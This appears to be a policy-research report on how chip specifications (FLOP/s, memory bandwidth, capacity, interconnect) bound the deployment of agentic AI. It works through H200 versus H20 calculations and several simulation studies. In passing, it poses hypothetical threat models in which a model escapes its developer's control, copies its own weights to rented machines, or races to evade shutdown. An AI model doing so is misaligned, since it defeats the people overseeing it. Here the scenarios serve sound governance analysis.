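# Which hardware characteristics best track risk from inference-heavy and agentic AI deployment

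## Agents, inference and the four hardware measures

Compute governance means controlling artificial intelligence through computing hardware. This is practical because advanced AI needs specialised chips, which few companies can make and inspectors can count, whereas anyone who has a trained model's file can copy it in secret. Governments therefore restrict who may buy chips above a certain specification. Researchers use the same specifications to estimate what a country or company could do with the chips it owns. Both use the specification as a proxy for the capacity to run dangerous AI systems, which nobody can measure directly.

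Most of the limits date from a time when the main worry was training, the computation that sets a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour). Running the finished model is called inference. Inference is increasingly used for agents, systems in which a model works in a loop: it calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results and continues towards a goal. A stolen model could run as one agent or as a hundred thousand, depending on the hardware. It is far from obvious which hardware property best tracks how many agents can run. The candidates are peak processing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect (the links between chips).

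### One agent, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The agent's first input contains the request, some standing instructions and a description of each available tool. Software splits this text into tokens, which are often parts of words. In the prefill phase, the chip processes all the input tokens in parallel and stores intermediate results for each one in memory. These stored results are called the KV cache, after the two sets of numbers it holds, "keys" and "values". The cache lets the chip generate each new token without reprocessing the earlier ones.

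In the next phase, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before it. The output might be some reasoning followed by a tool call, such as a command to open the faulty file. For each token, the chip must move the agent's KV cache and the model's weights, or the part of them in use, from memory to its processors, but it does little arithmetic on that data. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, accordingly describe prefill as often limited by computation and decode as limited by memory.

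The agent then waits while the tool runs, usually on an ordinary processor. During this time, the AI chip does nothing for this agent except hold its KV cache. When the tool returns the contents of the file, software appends them to the agent's context, the running record of everything so far. The chip then prefills only the new text, because a prefix cache (a KV cache kept between calls) stores the results for the text it has already processed. The agent decodes an edit, a tool applies it, and another call runs the test. The loop continues until the test passes or the agent stops.

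*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) traced this loop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, driving two open models on a pair of NVIDIA H100 chips. Most set-ups averaged between 12 and 62 turns per task. The cache supplied 84.6–99.5% of the input tokens, and decode took 91.0–98.6% of the time the model was running. Both models are small, at about 30 billion weights each, and the shares depend on the caches being kept between calls. With many long-running agents, the caches can outgrow the chip's memory. The system must fetch them from slower storage or compute them again, so prefill then takes substantial time.

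A chip usually serves several agents at once. It processes their requests as a batch. At each step, it reads the weights from memory once and generates the next token for every agent in the batch. Each agent still needs its own KV cache.

### The four measures

NVIDIA's Rubin graphics processing unit (GPU), the company's current data-centre chip, gives a sense of scale. 박 (2026) reported in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that at the start of December 2026 NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 racks a month, each with 72 of these chips. The figures below come from NVIDIA's specification. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes, and a terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes.

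| Measure | What it counts | One Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | The most arithmetic operations per second, at a stated number format | 17.5 quadrillion at 8 bits; 35 quadrillion at 4 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | Bytes per second between memory and processors | 19.2 TB/s |
| Memory capacity | Bytes the chip can hold ready for use | 288 GB |
| Interconnect bandwidth | Bytes per second to and from other chips | 3 TB/s within the rack; 0.45 TB/s to the wider network |

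Peak speed depends on the number format because a chip performs more operations per second on shorter numbers. US export law adjusts for this with a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs US export controls, defines TPP as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers' datasheets do, so TPP is the datasheet speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. For Rubin, that gives 4,000 × 16 = 64,000 at 16 bits, 17,500 × 8 = 140,000 at 8 bits, and 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 at 4 bits. The rule uses the highest value, and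 its threshold for the most tightly controlled chips was 4,800.

NVIDIA also advertises 50 quadrillion operations per second for 4-bit inference. That is a "sparse" figure, which assumes the chip can skip some numbers because they are zero. The rule uses only dense figures, which assume no skipping. The formula does not include memory.

The relevant memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and packaged beside the processor. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) compares it to a factory's stockroom and conveyor belt, with capacity as the size of the stockroom and bandwidth as the speed of the belt. When bandwidth is too low, the processors sit idle. HBM now makes up half the production cost of an AI chip. Rubin can read the entire contents of its HBM about 67 times a second, which limits decode because every token requires another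 read from memory. Processing speed has also grown faster than bandwidth for years. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of NVIDIA's chips on 64-bit numbers rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

The table omits interconnect latency, the delay on each message. Chips that share one large model during decode exchange small messages very often, and Ma and Patterson rank latency above bandwidth for such traffic. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) defines interconnect bandwidth as the total transfer rate over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, which does not include latency.

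Emphasizing speed and links makes sense for training. The training text exists in advance, so chips can process it in parallel and keep their processors busy. The arithmetic a run can complete is roughly the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the number of days. The largest runs use thousands of chips, which must keep combining their results, so they need fast links. Inference looked harmless by comparison because, as Ma and Patterson recall, it usually ran on one chip before large language models, while training needed a supercomputer. The US controls of October 2022 covered operations per second and the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others. A year later, when the Bureau asked for advice on exempting more chips, it still named the training of large-scale AI systems as its concern.

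### The four parts of deployment capacity

Deployment capacity is what a stock of hardware can run. It has four parts: whether a given model fits on the hardware, how many agents can run at once, how fast each agent works, and how many tokens they produce per day in total. No single number captures all four, and which part matters depends on the risk being considered. The scenarios that follow are hypothetical.

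Whether a model fits on a set of chips depends mostly on their memory capacity. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB, so it needs at least two Rubin chips before counting any memory for the agents' caches. This minimum matters if thieves copy the weights of a leading company's model, or if a model escapes its developer's control and copies its own weights to a rented machine. One working copy is enough to begin with, even if it is slow, so a limit on processing speed would do little. A shortage of memory could stop the copy from running, or force the weights into slower storage and make it run extremely slowly.

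The memory left over after the model's weights are loaded holds KV caches, so it limits how many agents can run at once. This would matter most to an operation like a fraud ring that uses AI voices to phone thousands of people simultaneously. No call has to run faster than human speech, but every call in progress needs its cache in fast memory. The limit is softer for agents that spend much of their time waiting for tools, since the operator can move their caches to cheaper memory while they wait, although this adds delay.

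An agent's speed depends chiefly on memory bandwidth and, where several chips share a model, on the latency of the links between them. Speed matters when an agent has to act before people can stop it, as when it has broken into a company's network and the security staff have just noticed, or when an AI system is trying to get out of reach before its operators can shut it down. The agent must see the result of one command before it can choose the next, so a thousand slow agents are a poor substitute for one fast one. However, a faster chip speeds up only the model's share of the work. On GAIA, a set of general-assistant tasks with a good deal of web searching, Yuan and colleagues found that tools took up to 28.7% of the running time.

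Total output matters most when nothing is urgent. An attacker searching all the world's open-source software for flaws does not care whether a particular file takes a minute or an hour, and a population of unsupervised agents doing AI research around the clock would not need quick results on each task either. In such cases the operator can use very large batches, so that each read of the weights from memory serves many agents. The processors then do more computation per byte, and peak FLOP/s becomes important again, provided the memory can hold all the caches. The number of chips matters as much as their type. Buying more of the same chip raises total output and the number of simultaneous agents almost in proportion, but increases each agent's speed much less.

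The number of agents a chip can run trades off against their speed and context length. A larger batch produces more tokens in total but slows each agent in it, and longer contexts leave room for fewer agents. An estimate of "agents per chip" therefore means little without a stated model, context length and speed.

### What hardware cannot show

A chip's specification is the same whatever runs on it. The memory that holds a mediocre chatbot could hold a model capable of finding serious flaws in software, so the release of a better model can immediately make existing chips more dangerous, even if no more are sold. Users' intentions can't be inferred from hardware either, because a bank searching its own systems for weaknesses and a criminal searching the bank's systems may run the same model with the same tools. Hardware measures are also a poor guide to whether safeguards are in place, because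 a model trained to refuse harmful requests needs about as much memory and bandwidth after somebody has removed the refusals.

Information about the customer has to come from something other than hardware measures. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule therefore depends on who uses the chip as well as how fast it is.

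### Tests of a good proxy

A hardware measure can still be a useful proxy for scale. Four tests help to compare the candidates.

The measure should rise with deployment capacity. If two chips have the same TPP but one has twice the memory bandwidth, their decode performance will differ greatly, and TPP will not reflect the difference. Since capacity has several parts, a measure may rise with some of them but not others.

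A hardware measure should be hard to design around. A manufacturer facing a limit can build a chip that falls just below it and use the freed resources to improve whatever the limit doesn't cover, so the wording of definitions matters. For example, the 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security requires any bandwidth between a chip and its working memory that does not count as interconnect to count as memory bandwidth, wherever the memory sits. Without that clause, a designer might have placed memory behind a link and argued that its bandwidth belonged in neither total.

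Someone must be able to measure the characteristic. A laboratory can do this for all four without great difficulty. The same rule requires an independent laboratory to confirm a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity before export, and allows it to test a sample from each batch. Checking chips already running in a distant data centre is much harder.

Finally, the measure should not cover harmless uses. The 2023 rule excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. This protects most gamers but depends partly on how the maker markets the chip. A measure of memory capacity could also cover harmless uses, because ordinary servers hold terabytes of ordinary memory for tasks such as running databases. The 2026 rule refers specifically to the capacity of memory inside the chip's own package, which distinguishes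 HBM from ordinary server memory.

How much each test matters depends on the purpose. An export limit has to pass all four. A forecaster can worry less about evasion, at least until a limit gives manufacturers a reason to redesign their chips. Forecasters hardly need to worry about harmless uses, because a forecast doesn't restrict anyone.

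## Calculations from first principles

A chip's datasheet and a few facts about a model are enough to calculate the maximum speed at which the chip could run that model and the maximum number of agents it could hold. Real systems fall short of these limits, sometimes badly, but the calculations still show which specification limits performance first.

### The formulas

In prefill, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token the model reads. That makes two operations per weight per token:

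*prefill time ≥ 2 × active weights × input tokens ÷ peak FLOP/s*

Active weights are the ones a model uses for a given token, which in an ordinary "dense" model is all of them. The formula omits most of the work of attention, in which each token draws on the tokens before it. This work grows with the square of the input length. *MLSYS·IM* (Janapa Reddi, 2026) estimates that it can make up 20–40% of prefill once the input passes about 4,000 tokens.

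For decode, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, use this limit:

*time per decode step ≥ the larger of (operations ÷ peak FLOP/s) and (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth), plus communication delay*

The bytes read include the weights, which are read once for the whole batch, and the KV cache of every agent in the batch. Only the larger of the compute time and the memory-read time counts, because a chip can fetch the next data while it computes on the last. The communication delay is the time that chips sharing a model spend waiting for one another, so it is zero on a single chip. Each step produces one new token for every agent, so an agent's speed is one divided by the step time, and total output is that speed times the number of agents.

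Finally, everything has to fit:

*weights + KV caches of all agents ≤ memory capacity*

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives the size of one cache as 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number. Layers are the successive stages of the model. Each layer has several "heads" that look up earlier tokens in parallel, and the KV heads are the sets of keys and values they use. The formula includes a 2 because the cache holds both keys and values.

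The two times in the decode formula are equal when the number of operations per byte read equals the chip's peak FLOP/s divided by its memory bandwidth. This ratio is the chip's ridge point. When work needs fewer operations per byte than this, memory bandwidth limits its speed and faster processors don't help; when it needs more, the processors are the limit.

NVIDIA's H200, a chip two generations older than Rubin, has a ridge point of about 206 operations per byte at 16 bits. Decode for a single user performs only one or two, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). That is why Davies and colleagues found that with few users the processors do 1% or less of the arithmetic they could. Prefill is above the ridge point because each weight the chip reads serves thousands of input tokens. As a result, *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports,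 lowering the processor's clock speed on real H200s slows prefill, while the main operations of decode wait on memory at any clock speed.

Ridge points have been rising. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) calculates 16-bit ridge points of 139 for NVIDIA's V100, 153 for the A100, 206 for the H200 and 281 for the B200. Rubin's is lower than the B200's, at about 208, but most of Rubin's extra speed is in lower-precision formats. At 8 bits, its ridge point is about 911, more than double the H200's 412. As ridge points rise, bandwidth becomes the limit for more kinds of work.

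### Two chips with similar memory

The H200 and the H20 are useful to compare because they differ much more in processing speed than in memory. NVIDIA designed the H20, a cut-down chip from the same generation, to stay under US limits on sales to China. At 8 bits, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second and the H20 about 296 trillion. The H200 has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, while the H20 has 96 GB and 4.0 TB/s. The H20 thus has 15% of the H200's TPP, 83% of its bandwidth and 68% of its memory capacity.

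Suppose each chip runs Llama 3 70B, a dense open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte per weight. Reading a 10,000-token input takes 2 × 70 billion × 10,000 = 1.4 quadrillion operations. At peak speed, this takes 0.7 seconds on the H200 and 4.7 seconds on the H20.

Generating each token requires reading all 70 GB of weights from memory, which takes 14.6 milliseconds on the H200 and 17.5 on the H20. A single user with a short context can therefore get at most 69 tokens per second on the H200 and 57 on the H20. The arithmetic takes only 0.07 milliseconds on the H200 and about 0.5 on the H20, and it adds no delay because it happens during the reads. In principle, NVIDIA could have slowed the H20's processors by a further factor of 30 without noticeably slowing generation for this user.

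With long contexts, memory capacity also limits how many agents a chip can run at once. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 KV heads of size 128. At one byte per number, its KV cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 bytes per token, or 16.4 GB for an agent with a 100,000-token context. The weights leave 71 GB free on the H200, enough for four such agents, and 26 GB on the H20, enough for one. With all four agents running, the H200 produces about 35 tokens per second for each, because every step reads four caches as well as the weights.

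With 1,000-token contexts, the caches are small enough for 433 agents to fit on the H200 and 158 on the H20. Each read of the weights then serves so many agents that arithmetic speed becomes the limit on both chips.

| Task | Measure that sets the limit | H200 | H20 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10,000 tokens | Peak FLOP/s | 0.7 s | 4.7 s | 6.7 |
| Writing for one user, short context | Memory bandwidth | 69 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s | 1.2 |
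| Holding agents with 100,000-token contexts | Memory capacity | 4 agents | 1 agent | 4 |
| Total output of those agents | Capacity and bandwidth | 142 tokens/s | 46 tokens/s | 3.1 |
| Total output, as many 1,000-token contexts as fit | Peak FLOP/s | about 13,900 tokens/s | about 2,100 tokens/s | 6.7 |

The same pair of chips can therefore differ by a factor of 1.2 or 6.7, depending on the job. TPP predicts the gap well for reading and for bulk output with short contexts, but it predicts the speed of a single agent poorly.

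The four-to-one ratio in the table depends heavily on the choice of a single chip, where the weights take up most of the H20's memory. Eight chips sharing one copy of the model would hold 64 agents on H200s and 42 on H20s, close to the ratio of their capacities. Storing the weights at 4 bits also narrows the gap, to six agents against three on a single chip. It nearly doubles decode speed for a short context too, because there are half as many bytes to read. Janapa Reddi puts the accuracy loss from 4-bit weights at under 0.5% with a well-calibrated method and at 10% or more with naive rounding. Software can therefore substitute for part of a memory upgrade, which is a problem for any rule that assumes a fixed number of agents per gigabyte.

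Each turn of an agent's loop involves both reading and writing. Suppose an agent has a 100,000-token context, including 1,000 new tokens from the latest tool call, and writes a 300-token reply. If the rest of the context is still cached, the H200 reads the new tokens in 0.2 seconds and writes the reply in 5.4 seconds. The H20 takes 1.4 seconds to read and 6.5 seconds to write. The whole turn takes only 40% longer on the H20, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H200's.

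If the system has discarded the cache, the chip must process all 100,000 tokens again. At this length, attention nearly doubles the arithmetic, so this step alone takes 14 seconds on the H200 and 92 on the H20. The whole turn then takes five times as long on the H20 as on the H200. For agents, the value of processing speed therefore depends heavily on whether caches are kept between calls. A forecaster who doesn't know this could misjudge the H20 by a factor of three or more.

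### Many chips sharing a model

The largest models do not fit on one chip, and smaller models also run faster when several chips each read part of the weights. Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA built a model called LIMINAL to estimate the limits of this approach. Its assumptions are that data always arrives at full bandwidth just when the processors need it, that software adds no overhead, that every agent in a batch has the same context length, and that each weight takes one byte. The hypothetical baseline chip has 4 TB/s of bandwidth, 96 GB of memory and 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, which amounts to the H20's memory attached to processors slightly faster than the H200's.

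With Llama 3 405B, a larger model from the same family as the one above, a single user with a 4,000-token context could get at most 86 tokens per second from 8 chips, 290 from 32 and 776 from 128. Lengthening the context to 128,000 tokens lowered the last figure only to 743. Somebody with slow chips and good links between them can therefore speed up an agent by adding chips, but the gain is less than proportional, since 16 times as many chips make one agent only 9 times as fast here.

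Communication delay explains the loss. Llama 3 405B has 126 layers, and LIMINAL assumes that the chips must synchronise three times in each. With more than 16 chips, it assumes a delay of 1.5 microseconds per synchronisation, or 0.57 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights on 128 chips takes about 0.72 milliseconds, so 44% of each step goes to synchronisation. Even with infinite memory bandwidth, the agent would run only slightly more than twice as fast.

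By the same arithmetic, the speed gained from more memory bandwidth depends on the synchronisation delay. Quadrupling the memory bandwidth of the 128 chips makes the agent about three times as fast if each synchronisation takes 0.2 microseconds, but only 1.7 times as fast if each takes 1.5 microseconds. A limit on memory bandwidth would therefore slow a well-connected cluster more than a badly connected one.

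LIMINAL also calculates how much memory models need. With a 128,000-token context, Llama 3 405B needs 409 GB for one user and 1,385 GB for 32 users. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model with 671 billion weights, needs 629 GB for one user but only 762 GB for 32, because its caches are far smaller. An estimate of agents per gigabyte based on one model would be badly wrong for the other.

If operators fill the memory with as many agents as it will hold, and bandwidth is the limit, every step reads the whole memory once. On LIMINAL's chip that takes 96 GB ÷ 4 TB/s = 24 milliseconds, so each agent gets about 42 tokens per second, whatever the model or the context length. Longer contexts reduce the number of agents that fit, which lowers total throughput. For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips, the total falls from 822,000 tokens per second with 4,000-token contexts to 26,000 with 128,000-token contexts. By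 the same reasoning, each agent would get 34 tokens per second on a full H200 and 42 on a full H20, though the H20 would hold fewer agents.

### Which upgrade helps

Another way to find the limiting specification is to improve each one slightly and see what changes. *MLSYS·IM*, an open-source modelling tool by Janapa Reddi, does this with formulas much like those above. In a calculation for Llama 3 8B on an A100, 10% more memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 8.8%, while 10% more FLOP/s had no effect.

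The 8.8% and the zero both follow almost directly from the decode formula. With 10% more bandwidth, the reads take 9.1% less time, and a small fixed overhead accounts for the difference from 8.8%. The zero arises because the formula takes the larger of two times, so shortening the smaller one changes nothing. It also depends on the chip serving one request at a time. Because both numbers come from the formula, Janapa Reddi's result illustrates the theory but is not independent evidence for it. When *MLSYS·IM* analysed the training of a 70-billion-weight model on 512 H100s, peak FLOP/s was the limit instead. Researchers have also measured the effect of cutting back the hardware itself.

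Serving more users at once does not always make full use of the processors. In another of Janapa Reddi's calculations, for a model with 7 billion weights, decode levelled off near 10 operations per byte as the batch grew, because each added agent had a separate cache that had to be read. The H100's ridge point is about 295 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth limited this model at every batch size.

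Ma and Patterson, who work on hardware at Google, reach a similar view by going through the directions in which models are developing. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, multimodal models handle images and video, and other systems have longer contexts or fetch documents to read. They judge that all of these strain memory capacity and bandwidth. The only exception is diffusion, which produces the whole output at once, refines it over several passes, and needs more computation. They therefore recommend that researchers improve memory and reduce the delay between chips rather than increase processing speed. This is expert opinion about bottlenecks, with no calculation behind each entry, but it carries some weight because Google designs its own AI chips.

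High-bandwidth flash, a proposed memory that stacks the kind of flash used in storage drives, would complicate a rule about memory. By the proposal's rough figures, one stack would hold 512 GB and read at 1,638 GB per second, while a current stack of HBM holds 48 GB at the same speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could not hold KV caches, which change with every token, but it could hold weights, which don't change during inference. A limit on HBM would then miss most of the memory that determines whether a model fits, and the HBM would be free for agents' KV caches.

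### When processing speed is the limit again

The argument for bandwidth depends on decode doing very little arithmetic per byte. Idle processors are expensive, so engineers have tried to increase that amount, with considerable success.

Batching is the oldest way to get more operations from each byte read. At one byte per weight, each agent in the batch adds two operations for every byte of weights that the chip reads. Ignoring caches, the H200 reaches its 8-bit ridge point of 412 operations per byte with 206 agents in the batch, while the H20 reaches its ridge point of 74 with only 37. Cutting a chip's processing speed therefore doesn't slow a lone user, but it makes the processors the bottleneck much sooner as users are added.

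The caches are the obstacle to this, because the number of operations per byte of cache depends more on the model's design than on the number of users. In the original form of attention, every head has its own keys and values, and the chip performs about one operation per byte of cache regardless of batch size. In Llama 3 405B, 16 heads share each set of keys and values. As contexts grow and reading caches takes up most of the time, the model approaches 32 operations per byte, according to Davies and colleagues. That is still below the ridge point of even the H20.

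Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, goes much further. The model stores one compressed record per token in each layer, and all 128 heads use it. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* puts the cache of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at 68.6 kilobytes per token. The figure for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, is 4.5 megabytes, 67 times as much. Unpacking the records at every step would waste this advantage, but software can change the order of the multiplications and work on the compressed records directly. This takes more arithmetic but many fewer memory reads. If the software also reuses each record after loading it, it performs about 200 operations per byte at 16 bits, which is close to the ridge point of the H200.

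Davies and colleagues calculate a limit of 512 operations per byte for the same design at 8 bits. That is slightly above the H200's ridge point and seven times the H20's. On an H20, the arithmetic of attention would take seven times as long as reading the cache, so most of the chip's high memory bandwidth would go unused. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on attention that adapts to the chip it runs on, describes this problem for the H20-3e, a later version with faster memory. Attention that suits the H800, a chip with about seven times the H20-3e's processing speed, is limited by processing speed on the H20-3e and leaves memory bandwidth unused. Developers who have only such chips can design attention differently, so the limit depends partly on which chips they designed the model for.

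Mixture-of-experts models divide most of their weights into "experts" and send each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 such experts per layer and uses eight for each token, along with one that every token shares, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights are used for each token. This keeps the arithmetic per token small for the model's size, but the memory must still hold all the weights because the next token could go to any expert. A thief running a single copy would need the memory for a very large model but could get something closer to the speed of a small one.

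LIMINAL assumes that the chips read all 671 billion weights for every token, even with one user, and calculates a ceiling of 52 tokens per second on eight chips. Each token uses only some of the model's experts, and reading only those should allow several times that speed. The assumption is more reasonable for large batches, because the tokens in a large batch together need nearly every expert.

Mixture-of-experts models also make it hard to keep the processors busy at large batch sizes. When each token uses eight of 256 experts, each expert receives on average one of every 32 tokens in the batch. An operator therefore needs a batch of about 9,000 requests to bring the experts to the B200's 16-bit ridge point of 281 operations per byte, while a dense model would need 281 requests. For 32 users with 1,000-token contexts, Davies and colleagues calculate 7.7 operations per byte for DeepSeek-V3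 and 62.8 for the dense Llama 3 405B.

Latent attention makes the huge batches possible because its small caches leave room for more requests. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* simulated 32 B200 chips serving requests of 8,192 tokens each. The system had room for 7,360 requests with DeepSeek-R1 but only 124 with GPT-3, although DeepSeek-R1 is nearly four times as large. DeepSeek-R1 needs a batch of about 9,000, and storing its weights at 8 bits frees enough memory to reach that. The paper concludes that the combination moves the bottleneck away from memory bandwidth. LIMINAL emphasizes bandwidth, but it also finds that arithmetic becomes the limit when DeepSeek-V3 fills 128 chips with 4,000-token contexts, and each user then gets 17 tokens per second instead of the usual 42.

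Spreading experts over many chips also creates traffic, since each token must be sent to its experts and the results sent back. With 128 requests per chip, one such exchange took 17.65 microseconds over NVIDIA's fast links within a rack and 151.8 microseconds over a slower 100 GB/s network. Ma and Patterson had smaller messages in mind when they ranked latency above bandwidth. Interconnect latency matters most for a few fast agents, while interconnect bandwidth matters most for large batches on a mixture-of-experts model.

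Speculative decoding can use some of the processors' idle capacity even when there is only one user. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one read of the large model's weights can yield more than one token. This speeds up the agent only when the large model accepts the drafts.

The simulation's 7,360 requests were fairly short, and agents' requests can be much longer. At 100,000 tokens each, the same memory would hold about 600 requests, and each expert would process about 19 tokens per step, far too few to reach the ridge point. But most memory reads would then be of caches, and latent attention does a lot of arithmetic for each byte of cache it reads. Whether processing speed or bandwidth is the limit then depends on the chip. By LIMINAL's count, DeepSeek-V3 needs about 90 operations per byte overall when serving 32 agents at 128,000 tokens each.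 That is above the H20's ridge point of 74, so the H20 would be limited by processing speed, but well below the H200's 412, so the H200 would be limited by bandwidth.

FLOP/s therefore still matters for inference. The counter-case is weakest for an actor running one or a few agents, who has too few simultaneous requests to fill a large batch.

### Which measure binds

| Situation | Measure that sets the limit |
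|---|---|
| Getting a large model to run at all | Memory capacity |
| One or a few agents writing | Memory bandwidth, then interconnect latency as more chips share the model |
| Many long-context agents, dense model | Capacity for their number, bandwidth for their speed |
| Many long-context agents, latent attention | Capacity for their number; for their speed, peak FLOP/s on chips with a low ridge point and bandwidth on others |
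| Reading new text, or old text after losing the cache | Peak FLOP/s |
| Bulk output with short contexts | Peak FLOP/s, if the batch fits in memory |
| Large batches on a mixture-of-experts model over many chips | Interconnect bandwidth, alongside peak FLOP/s |

A limit on TPP alone is weakest in the second row, which matters when an agent has to act faster than its human opponents. A limit on bandwidth alone leaves a different gap, because a chip with slow memory and fast processors could still read enormous amounts of text and produce bulk output from short contexts. Capacity matters in most rows, sometimes only because large batches require it, but it is a poor indicator of speed.

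Forecasters have less reason to choose a single measure. If they know the model, the typical context length and the share of input that comes from caches, they can put all four specifications into the formulas. Monitoring is harder because an inspector who sees only the hardware doesn't know which row applies.

### What the calculations leave out

Peak figures overstate real performance. Janapa Reddi puts sustained memory bandwidth at 70–85% of the datasheet figure. For a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits on two H100s, the formula gives 20.9 milliseconds per token, while published measurements are between 40 and 50. Davies and colleagues timed a single multiplication from Llama 3 405B on a real H100 at 736 microseconds, while LIMINAL predicted 146. They attribute much of the gap to software, including the delay in launching each operation. Compared with a detailed simulation of a commercial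 chip, LIMINAL overestimated performance by factors of about 1.6 to 2.3.

Errors of this size matter more when they affect chips unequally. A fixed delay slows faster chips by a larger percentage, which narrows the relative gap between them. If software added 20 milliseconds to every step in the earlier example, the H200's advantage in single-user decode would shrink from 20% to about 8%.

The formulas also describe a steady, evenly loaded system. In practice, tokens concentrate on popular experts, and requests arrive in bursts. LIMINAL estimates that with a batch of 64, the busiest of DeepSeek-V3's experts gets three times the average load even if the model picks experts at random, and the others must wait for it to finish. Janapa Reddi calculates that with ten copies of a model running at 80% of capacity, the slowest 1% of requests take about three times as long as they would on an idle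 system, and ten times as long at 95%. An operator who needs prompt responses therefore has to leave some of the hardware idle, so dividing total output by one agent's needs will overstate how many agents the hardware can serve.

The formulas also don't cover the time between an agent's calls to the model, when the system may move or delete the agent's cache. Finding out how often that happens, and how long contexts grow in practice, requires measuring agents in use.

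## Simulations and benchmarks that vary the hardware

If memory speed limits decode, slowing a chip's memory should slow decode, and slowing its processors should make little difference. This is awkward to test on a real chip because engineers can't change every specification separately. They can lower the processor's clock speed, for example, but can't halve the width of the memory bus. Some researchers therefore simulate chips or restrict how much memory the serving software may use. Others compare different chips, which changes several specifications at once.

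### Slowing one part of a simulated chip

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip from 2020, one clock cycle at a time. They cut one part of its memory system at a time to an eighth of normal, or made a delay eight times as long, and timed the matrix multiplications that take up most of inference. The prefill test processed 4,096 tokens at once, and the decode test processed 128, one for each request in a batch.

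| Change to the chip | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory clock cut to 1/8 | 60% | 68% |
| Main memory bus cut to 1/8 of its width | 34% | 51% |
| On-chip interconnect clock cut to 1/8 | 87% | 59% |
| L2 cache cut to 1/8 of its size | 71–80% | 1–3% |
| L2 cache delay raised 8-fold | 3% | 80% |

The on-chip interconnect carries data between the processor cores and the L2 cache, a small, fast store on the chip. In the export rules, "interconnect" means the link between one chip and another, and the simulation had only one chip. The hardware fills the L2 cache with whatever data the cores used recently, which makes it different from the KV cache.

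If a single component entirely determined speed, cutting it to an eighth would reduce speed by 87.5%. Slowing the on-chip interconnect reduced prefill speed by nearly that much. Shrinking the L2 cache also slowed prefill sharply, because prefill uses the same data many times and has to fetch it again from main memory if the cache can't hold it. Decode reuses much less data, so L2 cache size barely affects it.

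The results for main memory support the case for bandwidth, though less clearly than the decode formula does. Decode lost more speed than prefill under both cuts, but prefill still lost 60% when the memory clock fell to an eighth. A cut that deep raises the A100's ridge point from about 153 operations per byte to more than 1,200, so memory bandwidth starts to limit prefill too. A milder cut should separate the two phases better. Decode's loss was well short of 87.5%, so bandwidth was not the only limit on its speed at the normal memory clock. L2 cache latency mattered even more, and none of the four measures includes it.

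These numbers come from short contexts, averaging about 2,000 tokens, where attention is a small part of the work. Attention during decode depended heavily on main-memory bandwidth and much less on L2 delay. Agents' contexts are often at least ten times as long, so bandwidth probably matters more for agents than in the table. The DeepSeek-V3 results are less reliable because Ma and Forzani had no code for its latent attention and assumed that memory still limits it. A well-written implementation does enough arithmetic per byte to exceed the A100's ridge point.

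Batch size also matters. As Ma and Forzani put more tokens into each multiplication, the workload began to respond to hardware cuts like prefill rather than decode somewhere between 512 and 1,024 tokens. With very large batches, decode could therefore also depend on the parts of the chip that matter for prefill. The simulation cannot show whether bandwidth or peak FLOP/s matters more, because nearly all the cuts were to the memory system. The exception was switching off whole processor cores, which slowed prefill and almost every other program they tested.

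### When agents fill the memory

Memory capacity matters when many agents compete for space over minutes or hours, an effect that a simulation of single multiplications can't show. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) loaded real chips with agents until the chips could take no more. Such a test is hard to repeat because agents behave differently from run to run. When the researchers gave a coding agent the same tasks twice, the number of model calls per task differed by 76% of the average. They therefore recorded the agents once and replayed the recordings with exactly the same tokens.

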